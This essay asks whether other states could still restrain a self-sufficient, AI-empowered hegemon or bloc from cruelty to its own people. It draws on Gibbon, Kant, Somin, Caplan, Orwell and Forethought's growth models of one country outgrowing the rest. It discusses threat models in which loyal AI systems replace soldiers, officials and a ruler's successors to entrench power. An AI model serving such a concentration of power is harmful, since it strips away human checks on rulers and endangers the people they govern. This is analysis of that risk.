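# Whether Any Outside Check Would Remain on a Self-Sufficient AI-Empowered State or Bloc

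## What an outside check is and what AI self-sufficiency would change

An external check on a government is anything other states do, or might do, that makes it treat the people it already controls less cruelly than it otherwise would. Cruelty here means killing, torture, enslavement or severe repression. Such a check is different from restraint on what a state does to its neighbours. A government can respect every border for decades while running prison camps, and the armies and treaties that stop it from attacking other states may do nothing for the prisoners.

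A common explanation for why governments hold back from such cruelty is that rulers need the people they rule. Artificial intelligence has put that need in doubt. If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and labourers, a ruler might lose little by mistreating the people who used to do it. Could anyone outside the state still make the ruler hold back?

Suppose one country has robots that dig its ore, run its power stations and fight its wars, and AI systems that staff its ministries. It could do without everything it imports, and its forces could defeat all others combined. Its government locks up a tenth of the population, and the news gets out. Foreign governments can protest or stop trading with it, but stopping trade would change little, and they can't threaten it with anything it fears.

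Now suppose there are three such countries, roughly matched, each able to do terrible damage to the other two. If one of them opens the same camps, this time the others can threaten it. But they might not be willing to act for the sake of another country's people against a government that can hit back just as hard, and they may have camps of their own.

The lone country in the first world is a hegemon, a state so much stronger than all others that they cannot successfully oppose it. A bloc is a group of states that pool trade, technology and defence and act as one towards outsiders, and it could hold the same position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very fast AI progress, points out that a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become the world's government in practice, without anyone founding one.

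Nick Bostrom's term for the lead this would take is a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote his definition in *Against racing to AGI* and question whether the first country to build human-level AI would get such a lead. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue rivals in many ways while their nuclear deterrents stay intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which cancels those deterrents as well. Only a strategic monopoly would make a state a full hegemon, since a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities keeps some power to oppose it. It is unclear how likely any of this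 is. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an AI-driven surge in capability would be.

Self-sufficiency is the ability to keep an economy and armed forces running without goods, labour or consent from outsiders. It is different from strength, since all three powers in the second world are self-sufficient and none is a hegemon. It is also different from a state's independence from its own subjects, although the same machines might provide both.

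### Why rulers have needed people

States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in treating this reliance as a main reason states became more inclusive and responsive. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Autocrats conceded less, but they still needed people to staff the police and the army, and those people could refuse an order, overthrow the government or stand aside while others overthrew it.

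For cruelty the last point probably matters most, because camps need guards. Dependence on people was never a strong protection. The organisers of the twentieth century's mass killings found enough people to carry them out, and a ruler who needs a population's labour can extract it by force. But the dependence gave governments some reason for restraint, because a government that killed or terrorised too many people lost workers and taxpayers, and ran some risk that its own forces would turn on it.

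AI could remove a ruler's dependence on other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need personnel to use force, civil servants to run the government and a workforce to produce output. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could fill all those posts. The report adds that a ruler who had come to power with human backers could later replace them too, and so would not have to keep even the inner circle happy. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a dictator with automated soldiers and police could put down an uprising without depending on anyone's willingness to shoot.

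Tom Davidson, who researches AI-enabled coups, discussed an ordinary coup in Ghana on episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025). He noted that whoever took over still needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function well. Replacing people with AI might end that need. People could also lose power without a coup. Rose Hadshar, a colleague of Davidson's, discussed with 80,000 Hours what a focus on deliberate power grabs might miss. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one slower route, in which ministries automate to save money and improve services, and elections continue while voters' cooperation matters less each year.

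The economic half of the premise requires automated physical production as well as capable software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes machines that could extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, and build the next factories and power plants, so that industry grows without human labor. A country with such industry and enough ore and energy within its borders would need neither its own workers nor foreign ones.

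Oil states offer a partial precedent. Political scientists call governments that live on resource income instead of taxes "rentier states", and *Gradual Disempowerment* cites them as evidence that a state grows more autonomous from its citizens when it depends on them less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Saudi and Omani living standards, which also undermine the inference from a ruler's independence to the people's poverty, because a ruler who does not need the people may still choose to pay them. The precedent is also limited because oil states sell their oil abroad and buy much of their machinery and weaponry there. This trade reduces their dependence on their subjects but increases their dependence on outsiders, so we can learn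 little from them about a state that depends on neither.

A self-sufficient despotic state is one of several possible outcomes, since AI might also weaken governments. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty exists in a narrow corridor between a state too strong for its society and a state too weak to govern it. They think human-level AI could push countries out of the corridor in either direction, towards a "despotic Leviathan" with overwhelming powers of surveillance or towards an absent one, as private groups with their own AI outgrow the state.

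No state is self-sufficient in this sense in 2026. Forethought's report said in April 2025 that the dangers it described depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Software has improved quickly since then, but every government still depends on human soldiers, officials and workers, and every large economy still relies on foreign suppliers, especially of advanced chips.

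Some of the pressure on states to stop relying on humans comes from other states, which weakens the hope that rivalry will protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects governments to automate defence and administration because those that keep relying on humans will fall behind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects generals to automate too, because refusing a better machine will look irresponsible to them. It suggests that each country could insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. The paper is about war and the loss of human authority, not repression, but a soldier who can refuse to launch a missile can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Such a treaty would therefore have outsiders help preserve an internal check that a government might otherwise discard.

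### How outsiders can reach in

Outsiders can affect how a government treats its own people by using or threatening force, applying trade leverage, taking in those who leave, or setting an example as a better-run rival. In general, they must know what is happening and care enough to respond despite the losses to themselves. They must also be able to inflict losses that the government cannot absorb.

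Outside force can end a massacre even if the ruler does not want to stop. Outsiders must first learn of the massacre, through satellites or escaped witnesses, and want to stop it badly enough to fight. They must then win, or at least do more damage than the ruler can bear. They can do neither if the state is a hegemon. If it is their equal, they can hurt the government but not subdue it, and its victims may die in the war. AI could make outsiders more willing to intervene, because they could send machines instead of soldiers, but this helps only if the other side's machines are weaker.

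A threat demands less of outsiders than a war, but it works only if the ruler believes they will attack if the killing continues and hold back if it stops. If the ruler expects an attack either way, the threat gives the government no reason to spare anyone. Most threats between great powers have purposes other than stopping such killing. Nuclear deterrence protects states from attack, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states would threaten to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance.

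Trade leverage is the power to change another state's conduct by granting or withholding goods or market access it needs, and it is the outside check that self-sufficiency would affect most. Political scientists use "leverage" more broadly. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, as quoted in *Linkage & Leverage*, use it to mean an authoritarian government's vulnerability to outside pressure for democracy, whether through aid conditions, sanctions, diplomacy or military intervention. They pair it with "linkage", the density of a country's ties to the West through commerce, travel, media and civic groups. In *International Linkage and Democratization*, their study of autocracies after the Cold War, they found that leverage alone was rarely enough to democratise a country and that linkage contributed more consistently.

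Democratisation is a bigger demand than an end to torture, so the finding does not show that pressure fails against cruelty. But it is discouraging about a self-sufficient state, which could withstand an embargo and also cut the slower-acting ties with little harm to its economy. Its rulers might still want foreign schools for their children, or standing abroad, but they can give these up.

Outsiders with leverage must also choose to use it on the victims' behalf. Fortune (2026) describes a book's account of Mexican presidents whose economic reforms threatened the ruling party's elite. To compensate that elite, the presidents cracked down on opposition groups they had long tolerated. They also had to avoid alienating the United States and others, who were quick to punish governments that strayed from the Washington Consensus, the market policies that Washington favoured at the time. In this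 account, the foreign pressure was over economic policy, and repression was part of how the presidents made compliance acceptable to the elite at home.

Refuge works differently, since it can save people even if their government doesn't change its behaviour. They have to be able to leave, and a neighbouring state has to let them in, so there is no refuge if one power rules everywhere. When rulers needed workers and taxpayers, departures also hurt the government people fled, and the fear of losing them could moderate its behaviour. A ruler who has no use for the population loses nothing when people leave, and may even be glad to let them go. A ruler who wants to keep them in, whether out of ideology or spite or to stop them from talking, would have automated border guards and much better surveillance.

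The example of a better-run rival requires the least of foreigners, who need not know or care about anyone's suffering as long as their country does visibly better. Subjects and officials compare the two countries and grow restless, or the ruler sees that the freer country is richer and stronger and copies it. Both mechanisms assume that a country's strength depends on treating its people well. If robots produce the wealth, a cruel state need not fall behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that authoritarian states would expand their industry faster than democracies, by saving more or by ignoring environmental rules.

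### A simple condition for deterrence

A small inequality helps to keep these requirements apart. It is an expository device with invented numbers, and nobody has measured its terms. A ruler is deterred when

p × L > V

where p is the chance that outsiders act, L is the loss they can impose and V is the value of the cruelty to the ruler. More exactly, p is the added chance that the ruler believes the cruelty would bring: sanctions that will stay in place whatever the government does contribute nothing. The rule also assumes a ruler who weighs gains and losses coolly, which is generous to some.

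Suppose the ruler gains 10 (V) by going ahead and outsiders can impose a loss of 100 (L). The chance that they act must then exceed 10% to deter the ruler. If self-sufficiency cuts the loss to 20, because an embargo no longer hurts and only a few other penalties are left, the chance must exceed 50%. Few threats made on behalf of foreigners are that credible. Once L falls below 10, the ruler would go ahead even if punishment were certain.

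Automation can also change V, the ruler's gain from cruelty minus the losses it causes at home. Suppose persecuting a minority is worth 30 to the ruler, but lost labour and the danger of mutiny take away 20, so V is 10. Automating the workforce and the army removes those losses and raises V to 30. If L stays at 100, deterring the ruler would then require outsiders to be three times as likely to act as before. Automation can also lower V, because forced labour is worth little to someone with robots and there is less reason to terrorise people who can no longer rebel. Which effect is larger depends on why the ruler was cruel, and automation doesn't weaken the motive of a ruler who hates the group.

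Under a hegemon, L is close to zero, so the product of p and L is too, even if other governments are so well informed, united and outraged that p is very high.

In a balanced world L may be enormous while p is near zero. Suppose a rival could inflict a loss of 1,000 but would bring equal ruin on itself, so the ruler puts the chance of it doing so at 0.5%. The expected loss is 5, which is too small to make the ruler close the camps. A much smaller penalty that the rival could impose without ruining itself would work better. A loss of 15 with a 70% chance of being imposed gives an expected loss of 10.5, which is just enough. Trade sanctions have often been modest penalties of this kind, and self-sufficiency takes them away. The three powers of the second world would be left with weapons too dangerous to use over someone else's prisoners, unless they had a stake in the matter, such as kinship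 with the victims, refugees at the border, or the chance to weaken a rival by taking up its victims' cause.

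## What political theorists say about one world power and about several

The English historian Edward Gibbon thought that a tyrant's subjects were better off if the tyrant had neighbours. In *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*, a chapter of his *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), he wrote that a modern European tyrant might meet no resistance from his conscience or his people. The tyrant would still feel a "gentle restraint" from the example of other rulers, their censure, the advice of his allies and his own fear of his enemies. Anyone who offended him could cross a nearby border, make a new career, complain freely and perhaps take revenge.

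Gibbon thought the Roman world under the emperors was a "safe and dreary prison" for anyone the ruler disliked. A fugitive who got past the frontier would find ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language he didn't speak, or dependent kings who would hand him back to please the emperor. Foreign states could likewise keep their formal independence under a future hegemon and still return its refugees.

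The same chapter contains the best evidence against a simple version of this view. Gibbon picked the years between the death of Domitian and the accession of Commodus, AD 96 to 180, when Rome also had no equal, as the happiest and most prosperous in human history. He credited a run of good emperors, and added that this happiness was unstable because it depended on the character of one man. The eighty years before that period had been almost unbroken tyranny. On this account, a sole power need not be cruel, but nothing outside it limits the harm a bad ruler can do.

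Gibbon observed in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* that the Europe of his day had twelve kingdoms, three larger republics and many smaller states, so one state might have a very able ruler while another had a foolish one. He thought "fear and shame" among these states restrained tyranny. One of his notes gives a small example of shame: Louis XVI, who read English history, took offence at a passage that seemed to compare him to two feeble late Roman emperors. There is no sign that this changed how he governed France.

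The restraint Gibbon described had two limits that he passed over quickly. First, he said that Europe's states resembled one another in religion, language and manners, and a ruler is more likely to feel the censure of people whose opinion he values. Second, the refuge he described suited people of some standing, who could expect a "new fortune" abroad. The same competing kingdoms shipped huge numbers of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, who had no such refuge.

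Eight years later Immanuel Kant argued in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* that rulers' own ambition restrains them. A government that stops its citizens from pursuing their own welfare saps the country's energy, especially in commerce. A poorer country has less power abroad, so rulers who want power gradually lift restrictions and allow religious freedom. Kant added that this works only if rulers understand their own interest. This restraint would weaken as machines took over people's work. Some of it might last for a while, for instance if the best AI research still came from human scientists who dislike working in fear.

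In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant called a world under one power a universal monarchy. Kleingeld explains in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that he meant a global empire that forms when one strong state absorbs the rest. Kant expected it to produce "soulless despotism" and the peace of a graveyard. He also expected it to collapse into anarchy eventually, because he thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows. That was reasonable when orders travelled by horse, but a government with automated officials and cameras in every district might be as strong at its edges as at its centre.

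### What people lose when there is nowhere else

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who favours open borders and dislikes nationalism, made a modern version of the case in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. His main concern is that people could not leave a world government that turned oppressive or corrupt. A voter has almost no chance of changing an election, but a migrant chooses which government to live under and so has good reason to learn about the options. Somin admits that a world government might open borders between its regions, which would help people escape a bad local authority but not the central one.

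Somin also thinks a world government would face no pressure from rivals. States now compete for investment and skilled workers and copy what succeeds elsewhere. Freer societies can also inspire change in more oppressive ones. Somin believes the West did this in communist Eastern Europe, and that Spain and Portugal probably did it in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. He offers these as illustrations and doesn't try to separate the influence of example from other causes, such as the war Argentina's junta had just lost.

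Somin's argument about weapons is weaker. He says that a world government with the only nuclear arsenal could destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others, because nobody could retaliate. But no nuclear power is known to have promised to retaliate if another one bombs its own citizens, so people may not have that protection now. He also suggests that fear of foreign intervention has partly restrained dictators such as Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad from using chemical weapons at home. Both men used such weapons on their own people, so this fear can at most have prevented other attacks.

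An arithmetic mistake makes his case look weaker than it is. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and puts the chance over a century at 37%. But 0.99 to the hundredth power is about 0.37, which is the chance that the democracy survives, so the chance that it becomes a dictatorship is about 63%.

The same calculation can be applied to that world divided into three states of equal population, each with the same 1% risk, assuming that their fates are independent and that no dictatorship ever ends. After a century, the chance that all three are dictatorships is about 25%, and the chance that at least one is a dictatorship is about 95%. The expected share of humanity under dictatorship is 63% whether or not the world is divided.

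Dividing the world among several powers therefore doesn't, by itself, make the average person safer. It raises the chance that some country stays free, but that country helps people elsewhere only if it takes them in, inspires them, or pressures or defeats their rulers. The fates of real countries also aren't independent, since a technique for seizing power in one can spread to the others.

### Caplan on rivals and successors

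In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) describes how freer rivals might bring down a totalitarian state without invading it. He starts from how such regimes have ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were never conquered, but the men who followed Stalin and Mao were less willing to kill on the same scale. A reader's summary in Caplan's Econlib post *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* attributes to him the view that totalitarian regimes could last far longer if successors repressed people as ruthlessly as founders did. On this view, the Soviet leaders gradually lost their nerve, and the system collapsed under Mikhail Gorbachev. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, lists resistance as a cause of such collapses,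 along with war and failed succession.

Caplan next explains why successors lose their nerve. In a passage from the chapter that he quoted on the economics site Econlib (2005), he says that a totalitarian state among freer ones must expose potential successors to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind. To keep up, it needs people who read foreign science, negotiate with foreign companies and see how foreigners live. Some of those people will one day run the country, and they may no longer believe that its system is the best.

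A world state avoids this dilemma because it has no rival to fall behind and no outside world to hide from its future leaders. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the main technological danger. As Somin summarises the chapter, new technology might extend rulers' lives, screen their successors for loyalty and conformity, and make plots easier to detect. In another extract on Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. Somin guesses that even if a world government existed, global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far less likely than not.

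Rivals can also help a repressive regime. According to the same reader's summary, Caplan believes that war helps dictators justify ruthless repression at home. The reader then asked why, if so, the successors of twentieth-century dictators so often lost their nerve, and pointed to what they had seen of Western prosperity. Both effects could be real, since a foreign rival can make repression easier to defend if it is threatening, but can also lead officials to doubt their own system if it is rich. Its overall effect may depend on whether officials mostly fear it or envy it.

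AI could undermine the exposure step. If machines did a state's research, it would have less need to send engineers abroad or let future leaders work with foreigners. It could use AI to study foreign technology without the risk that its researchers would emigrate. Officials might still pick up some foreign ideas about government from models trained on the world's writing, though a careful regime would try to train those ideas out of the models. The state might also fall behind for lack of ore, energy or chips, but that would give it little reason to expose its future leaders to other countries.

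Succession is harder to automate. A dictator could leave power to an AI system trained to continue his programme, and the system would not grow old or be won over by a visit to a foreign country. But the regime would want to replace it as better systems became available, and each replacement would be another succession. Someone would have to check that the new system had the same aims, and whoever did so could change those aims. If developers can reliably give AI systems the aims they choose, they will have come close to solving the problem that Caplan thought would limit such regimes. Otherwise, the founder's programme might drift faster than it would under human heirs, though it would not necessarily become more merciful.

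Of the steps in Caplan's argument for keeping the world divided, foreign defeat is the one AI weakens least. If machines handled both research and succession, a closed dictatorship with rivals would be almost as secure from foreign example as a world state. Its rivals would matter mainly because they could still defeat it in a war, or threaten to. If they could do neither, Caplan's argument would lose much of its force.

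### Orwell's case that several powers protect nobody

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell predicted a world in which the great powers could not beat one another. He argued that ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Muskets and rifles helped revolutionaries and small nations, whereas tanks, battleships and bombers helped large states. Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build an atomic bomb, so he expected it to strengthen states against individuals still further. AI has some of both qualities, because copying a finished model is cheap but training the most advanced ones takes enormous data centres. An automated army with factories behind it would be more like the battleships, which favoured large states.

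Orwell expected two or three "super-states" to divide the world. Following the American writer James Burnham, he pictured each as self-contained, cut off from the others and ruled by a self-appointed oligarchy. The super-states would probably agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another, and use or threaten it only against people who couldn't retaliate. Large wars might end, but the oppressed would lose what power they had to revolt, and Orwell feared an era as stable as the slave empires of antiquity.

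He developed the idea in his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), through a forbidden book that the regime attributes to its chief enemy, Emmanuel Goldstein. In Goldstein's account three superstates fight endlessly over the territory between them, but no two of them together could conquer the third. Each can feed and supply itself. The war uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and harder to control, and citizens never meet foreigners, in case they discover how similar they are. (Later in the novel a Party official claims to have helped write the book, so it is not quite a statement of Orwell's own views, but the essay makes much of the same argument in his own voice.)

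Goldstein's book also contains an answer to Kant. It argues that in earlier ages a country that might lose a war had to face facts and stay reasonably efficient, but that the rulers of a state nobody can conquer need do neither and can make people believe whatever they like. Kant and Caplan both thought that a repressive state would fall behind its rivals and that this would frighten its rulers. If conquest is impossible, falling behind might not frighten them.

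Orwell's conclusion assumes that the powers need no trade with one another, that none can conquer another, and that their people have little contact. The assumption about trade was a poor prediction. World trade grew enormously after 1945, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union was buying large amounts of American grain. But AI-driven self-sufficiency would create much the same condition Orwell assumed. Even then, the powers might still gain from trade and so have something to lose if it stopped. A threat to stop selling luxuries might make a government drop a minor cruelty it cares little about, but probably not a campaign of killing it regards as essential.

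The premise about conquest has held up better among nuclear powers, and current proposals for deterrence between AI powers aim to preserve it by stopping any one of them from becoming dominant. Even if the premise failed, the people inside these states might not be any safer. A ruler who feared invasion could respond by building better machines. Conquest could free a population, as it did in 1945, or leave it under a worse ruler. If one power kept winning, it would become a hegemon.

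The premise about contact was the one that failed most clearly during the Cold War. Orwell thought radio had insulated nations from one another, but foreign stations reached millions of listeners in the Soviet bloc, and many East Germans watched West German television. A self-sufficient AI power could probably seal itself off better. It would not need the traders, engineers and visiting experts who carry news across borders, and it could use machines to detect forbidden broadcasts, avoiding the risk that human monitors would be tempted by them. Outsiders would also have better tools for seeing in and perhaps for getting messages through, so it is hard to say which side would prevail.

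Orwell thought only slow and unpredictable changes in population might upset the balance. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that, like everyone else in 1945, he failed to foresee what would happen when one of the super-states collapsed. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without being conquered. This counts against his forecast, but much less against his reasoning, because the country was neither self-contained nor cut off, and its leaders could see what they were missing. It had also not automated its police or army.

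Several powers might still be better than one even if all three premises held. Orwell assumed that an oligarchy would rule each of them, but neither the bomb nor self-sufficiency guarantees that. If one was a democracy, its people would be much better off than people in the others, and its voters might care about prisoners abroad. The powers might also break their tacit agreement to leave one another alone. Arming a rival's persecuted minority, or giving refuge to its scientists, can weaken the rival with few resources, and the minority may benefit even if nobody involved cares about it.

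Such agreements may not break down often. Somin argues that a few large powers can cooperate on problems such as climate change and financial crises without a world government, because each knows that the arrangement would collapse if it stopped doing its share. But the same incentive would also help three governments that each wanted to rule at home without outside interference. They would need only to refrain from helping one another's dissidents, and each could punish a breach by helping the offender's dissidents in return.

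When there are several powers, comparison is the advantage they would find hardest to bargain away, because a better country influences others just by existing. Even when comparison doesn't cause a crisis, it can give leaders who have lost faith in their system for domestic reasons some idea of what to do next. Gorbachev's generation could look at working alternatives a few hours away by plane. After centuries of a single world government, a disillusioned ruler would have only old books and his own imagination to draw on.

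### The case for one government

If several powers protect their subjects so unreliably, a single government that at least ended war might be worth the risk. Kant made part of this case in the essay where he also praised rivalry. He complained that rulers had no money for public education because they had committed it all to future wars, and that constant preparation for war stunted human development. He expected that, after enough devastation, states would give up their lawless freedom and join a league with common laws and a united power to enforce them, where even the smallest state could expect security and justice.

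Peace of that kind could reduce cruelty as well as war. A government with no foreign enemies loses one of its usual excuses for locking people up, and has less reason to rush its soldiers and officials out of their jobs to keep up with a rival. A world government could also remove a provincial ruler who tortured his people, which foreign states rarely manage to do. It would be an outside check on every government except itself. Kant argued that anyone with nobody above him will abuse his power, but that whoever stands above him is human too and also needs a master. He thought a complete solution was impossible.

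Somin thinks ordinary agreements can provide many of the benefits of world government. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut ozone-destroying pollution, and the treaties that lowered trade barriers. But these were fairly favourable cases, because most countries gained from joining and none had to trust a rival with its survival. Agreements to limit AI weapons might be much harder, since a state that cheated could gain a decisive lead. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* accepts that the world may need global monitoring and enforcement to stop dangerous uses of powerful technologies, but warns that a totalitarian movement could capture the institutions responsible. Caplan goes further and argues that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could easily lead to a worse one.

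How a world government forms may matter as much as whether it exists. Kleingeld argues that Kant rejected an empire that absorbs other states but kept a voluntary federation, with power to enforce its laws, as his long-term ideal. She says most readers wrongly think he opposed world government in general. On her reading, he wanted to start with a looser league that could settle disputes but not coerce its members while countries developed politically. He also came to oppose forcing states to join. He thought people without any government gain from having one, even a despotic one. But people who already live under a state may have rights that a stronger state would destroy, and forcing them into a union takes away their power to make their own laws.

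The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Kleingeld quotes, thought it would be enough for the great powers, or all the nuclear powers, to agree on a world state and then force the other countries to join, and he didn't require those countries to be democracies. Kleingeld replies that the citizens of the countries forced to join would lose their political autonomy. A bloc that came to dominate the world through a lead in AI would look much more like Carson's union than Kant's federation. Its members might hold elections and treat their own citizens well, but the people of the countries it absorbed would have no vote on the terms and no other power to turn to if the terms got worse.

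## Growth models of whether one country or bloc could outgrow the rest

A bloc could dominate the world without forcing any country to join it. If its economy grew faster than everyone else's for long enough, other countries would have only a tiny share of world output and little power to punish the bloc's government. Tom Davidson examined this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He called the piece speculative and set aside war and the threat of war to focus on the economics.

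Davidson points out that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage by building factories on its own land, without breaking any international norm. This would not give other states the obvious reason to unite against it that invading its neighbours would.

### How a small lead could become a large one

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. If one produces 60 units and the other 40, and both grow at 3% a year, the split will still be 60 to 40 in a century.

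Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end this pattern. He has in mind AI that automates physical work as well as mental work. A country today can spend its income on more machines, but it can't quickly buy more workers. With AGI it could buy robots and chips that do what workers do, use the extra output to buy more of them, and so on. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, which economists call superexponential growth. He illustrates it with this equation:

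Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. With starting outputs of 60 and 40, and k at 0.001 a year, the equation gives the following results.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth per year | Rival's growth per year |
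|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% | 10% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 600% | 12% |

Most of the leader's gain comes at the end. Its share rises by only nine points in the first ten years, which a rival government might attribute to a good decade. The rival also never gets poorer, and by the last row its people produce almost three times what they did at the start. Its voters may therefore see no emergency while their country loses nearly all its weight in the world economy.

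The two economies follow the same curve, with the rival a little over eight years behind. That lag means a small gap in output when growth is slow, but an enormous one once output doubles in months. In a similar calculation by Davidson, a country that is 50% bigger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both economies later speed up until output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as its rival.

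The size of the initial lead matters a great deal. If two powers started at 51 and 49 with the same k, the leader would reach a 98% share only when it was growing at roughly 6,000% a year. Physical limits might well stop the acceleration before then, so two powers that began almost level could stay roughly level.

The leader's growth must eventually hit some limit, since the equation makes its output infinite after 16 years and eight months. Once the leader slowed down, the rival would keep accelerating and, if the leader let it, catch up some years later. The lead is therefore temporary unless the leader uses it to obtain something lasting.

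The equation also assumes that a country's growth depends on its own size. This describes the present poorly, since small countries import machines and ideas and often grow as fast as large ones. Davidson's first three objections to his own argument are about what a country gets from outside.

### Trade and missing inputs

If countries trade freely, growth depends on the economy of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Above that threshold, it can refuse to trade and still grow faster, so it can also insist on trade terms that protect its lead.

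He thinks the leading AI country could cross the threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the ratio of the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 72% of world output. The same calculation gives China two thirds. This use of the precedent is generous, because Britain took four centuries to reach only 8%, and by then Germany and the United States had copied much of its industry.

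A bloc would have less far to go than a single country. Davidson's rough figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5% of world output. By that count they are already past the threshold, but losing Australia alone would take them below it. Small members would therefore have bargaining power at the start, but would lose it as the bloc outgrew the rest of the world.

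Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace those machines. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade would hurt everybody. If it cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half.

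The result depends on both sides losing the same proportion. Suppose a leader producing 60 loses two thirds of its output while the others, producing 40, lose half. Each side then produces 20, and the lead is gone. The outcome would depend on who held the scarcest machines and how quickly the other side could replace them.

Davidson thinks a leader would more likely separate from the others gradually, accepting slower growth for a while. The slowdown would be short if output were doubling every year or even every week. But a country probably needs foreign chips and tools to reach that kind of growth. Until it does, its suppliers can still put pressure on it, though they would probably use most of that pressure to bargain for access to its AI.

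### Copying the leader

Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others, more seriously than the other objections he considers. Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it, which helps explain how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance rose as the model used more computing power to answer, and Davidson thinks even this graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign companies can also train their own models on the output of a model they rent, and engineers can take apart a robot they have bought.

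The leader's own companies would do much to spread the technology to other countries. Davidson imagines American firms with vast amounts of machine intelligence but only a minority of the world's factories, workers and raw materials. They could earn a lot by directing German workers in German factories, and they would compete with one another for the business. The first advanced robots might then operate in Germany and build the next generation there. American shareholders might own them, but the German government could tax, regulate or, in a crisis, seize them.

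He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop diffusion. It would have to forbid many profitable sales and make itself poorer for a time, against the wishes of its own businesses. He sees two likely ways for this to happen. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and economy, or the United States and its allies might extend their chip export controls into a wider attempt to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could likewise try to outgrow the United States and its allies.

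That conclusion is bad news for people inside the leading country, because a government that could overrule its companies and impose those sacrifices would probably have escaped many of its domestic restraints already. Among the states that might outgrow the rest of the world, those run by a small clique would find it easiest to do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that a short lead could be enough even without much effort to block copying, because leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If one country's AI systems were making progress at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, and the country's products would be obsolete before foreign engineers understood them. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because spies would have no human researchers to bribe.

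Davidson answered that other countries would also have powerful AI, either their own or rented from the leader, and so could copy faster. He also thought that companies reveal more by selling products and publishing results than they lose to spies. Kokotajlo agreed that other countries would copy faster if they had comparable AI, but he didn't expect them to get it in time.

They disagree largely about timing. Davidson expects progress in AI software to level off while most of the new factories are still unbuilt, giving others years to catch up. Kokotajlo expects software and industry to accelerate together, so the leader might own more than half of the world's useful capital before its rivals had similar AI. Davidson came to accept that the United States could plausibly outgrow everyone else in such a scenario, but he remained less certain than Kokotajlo.

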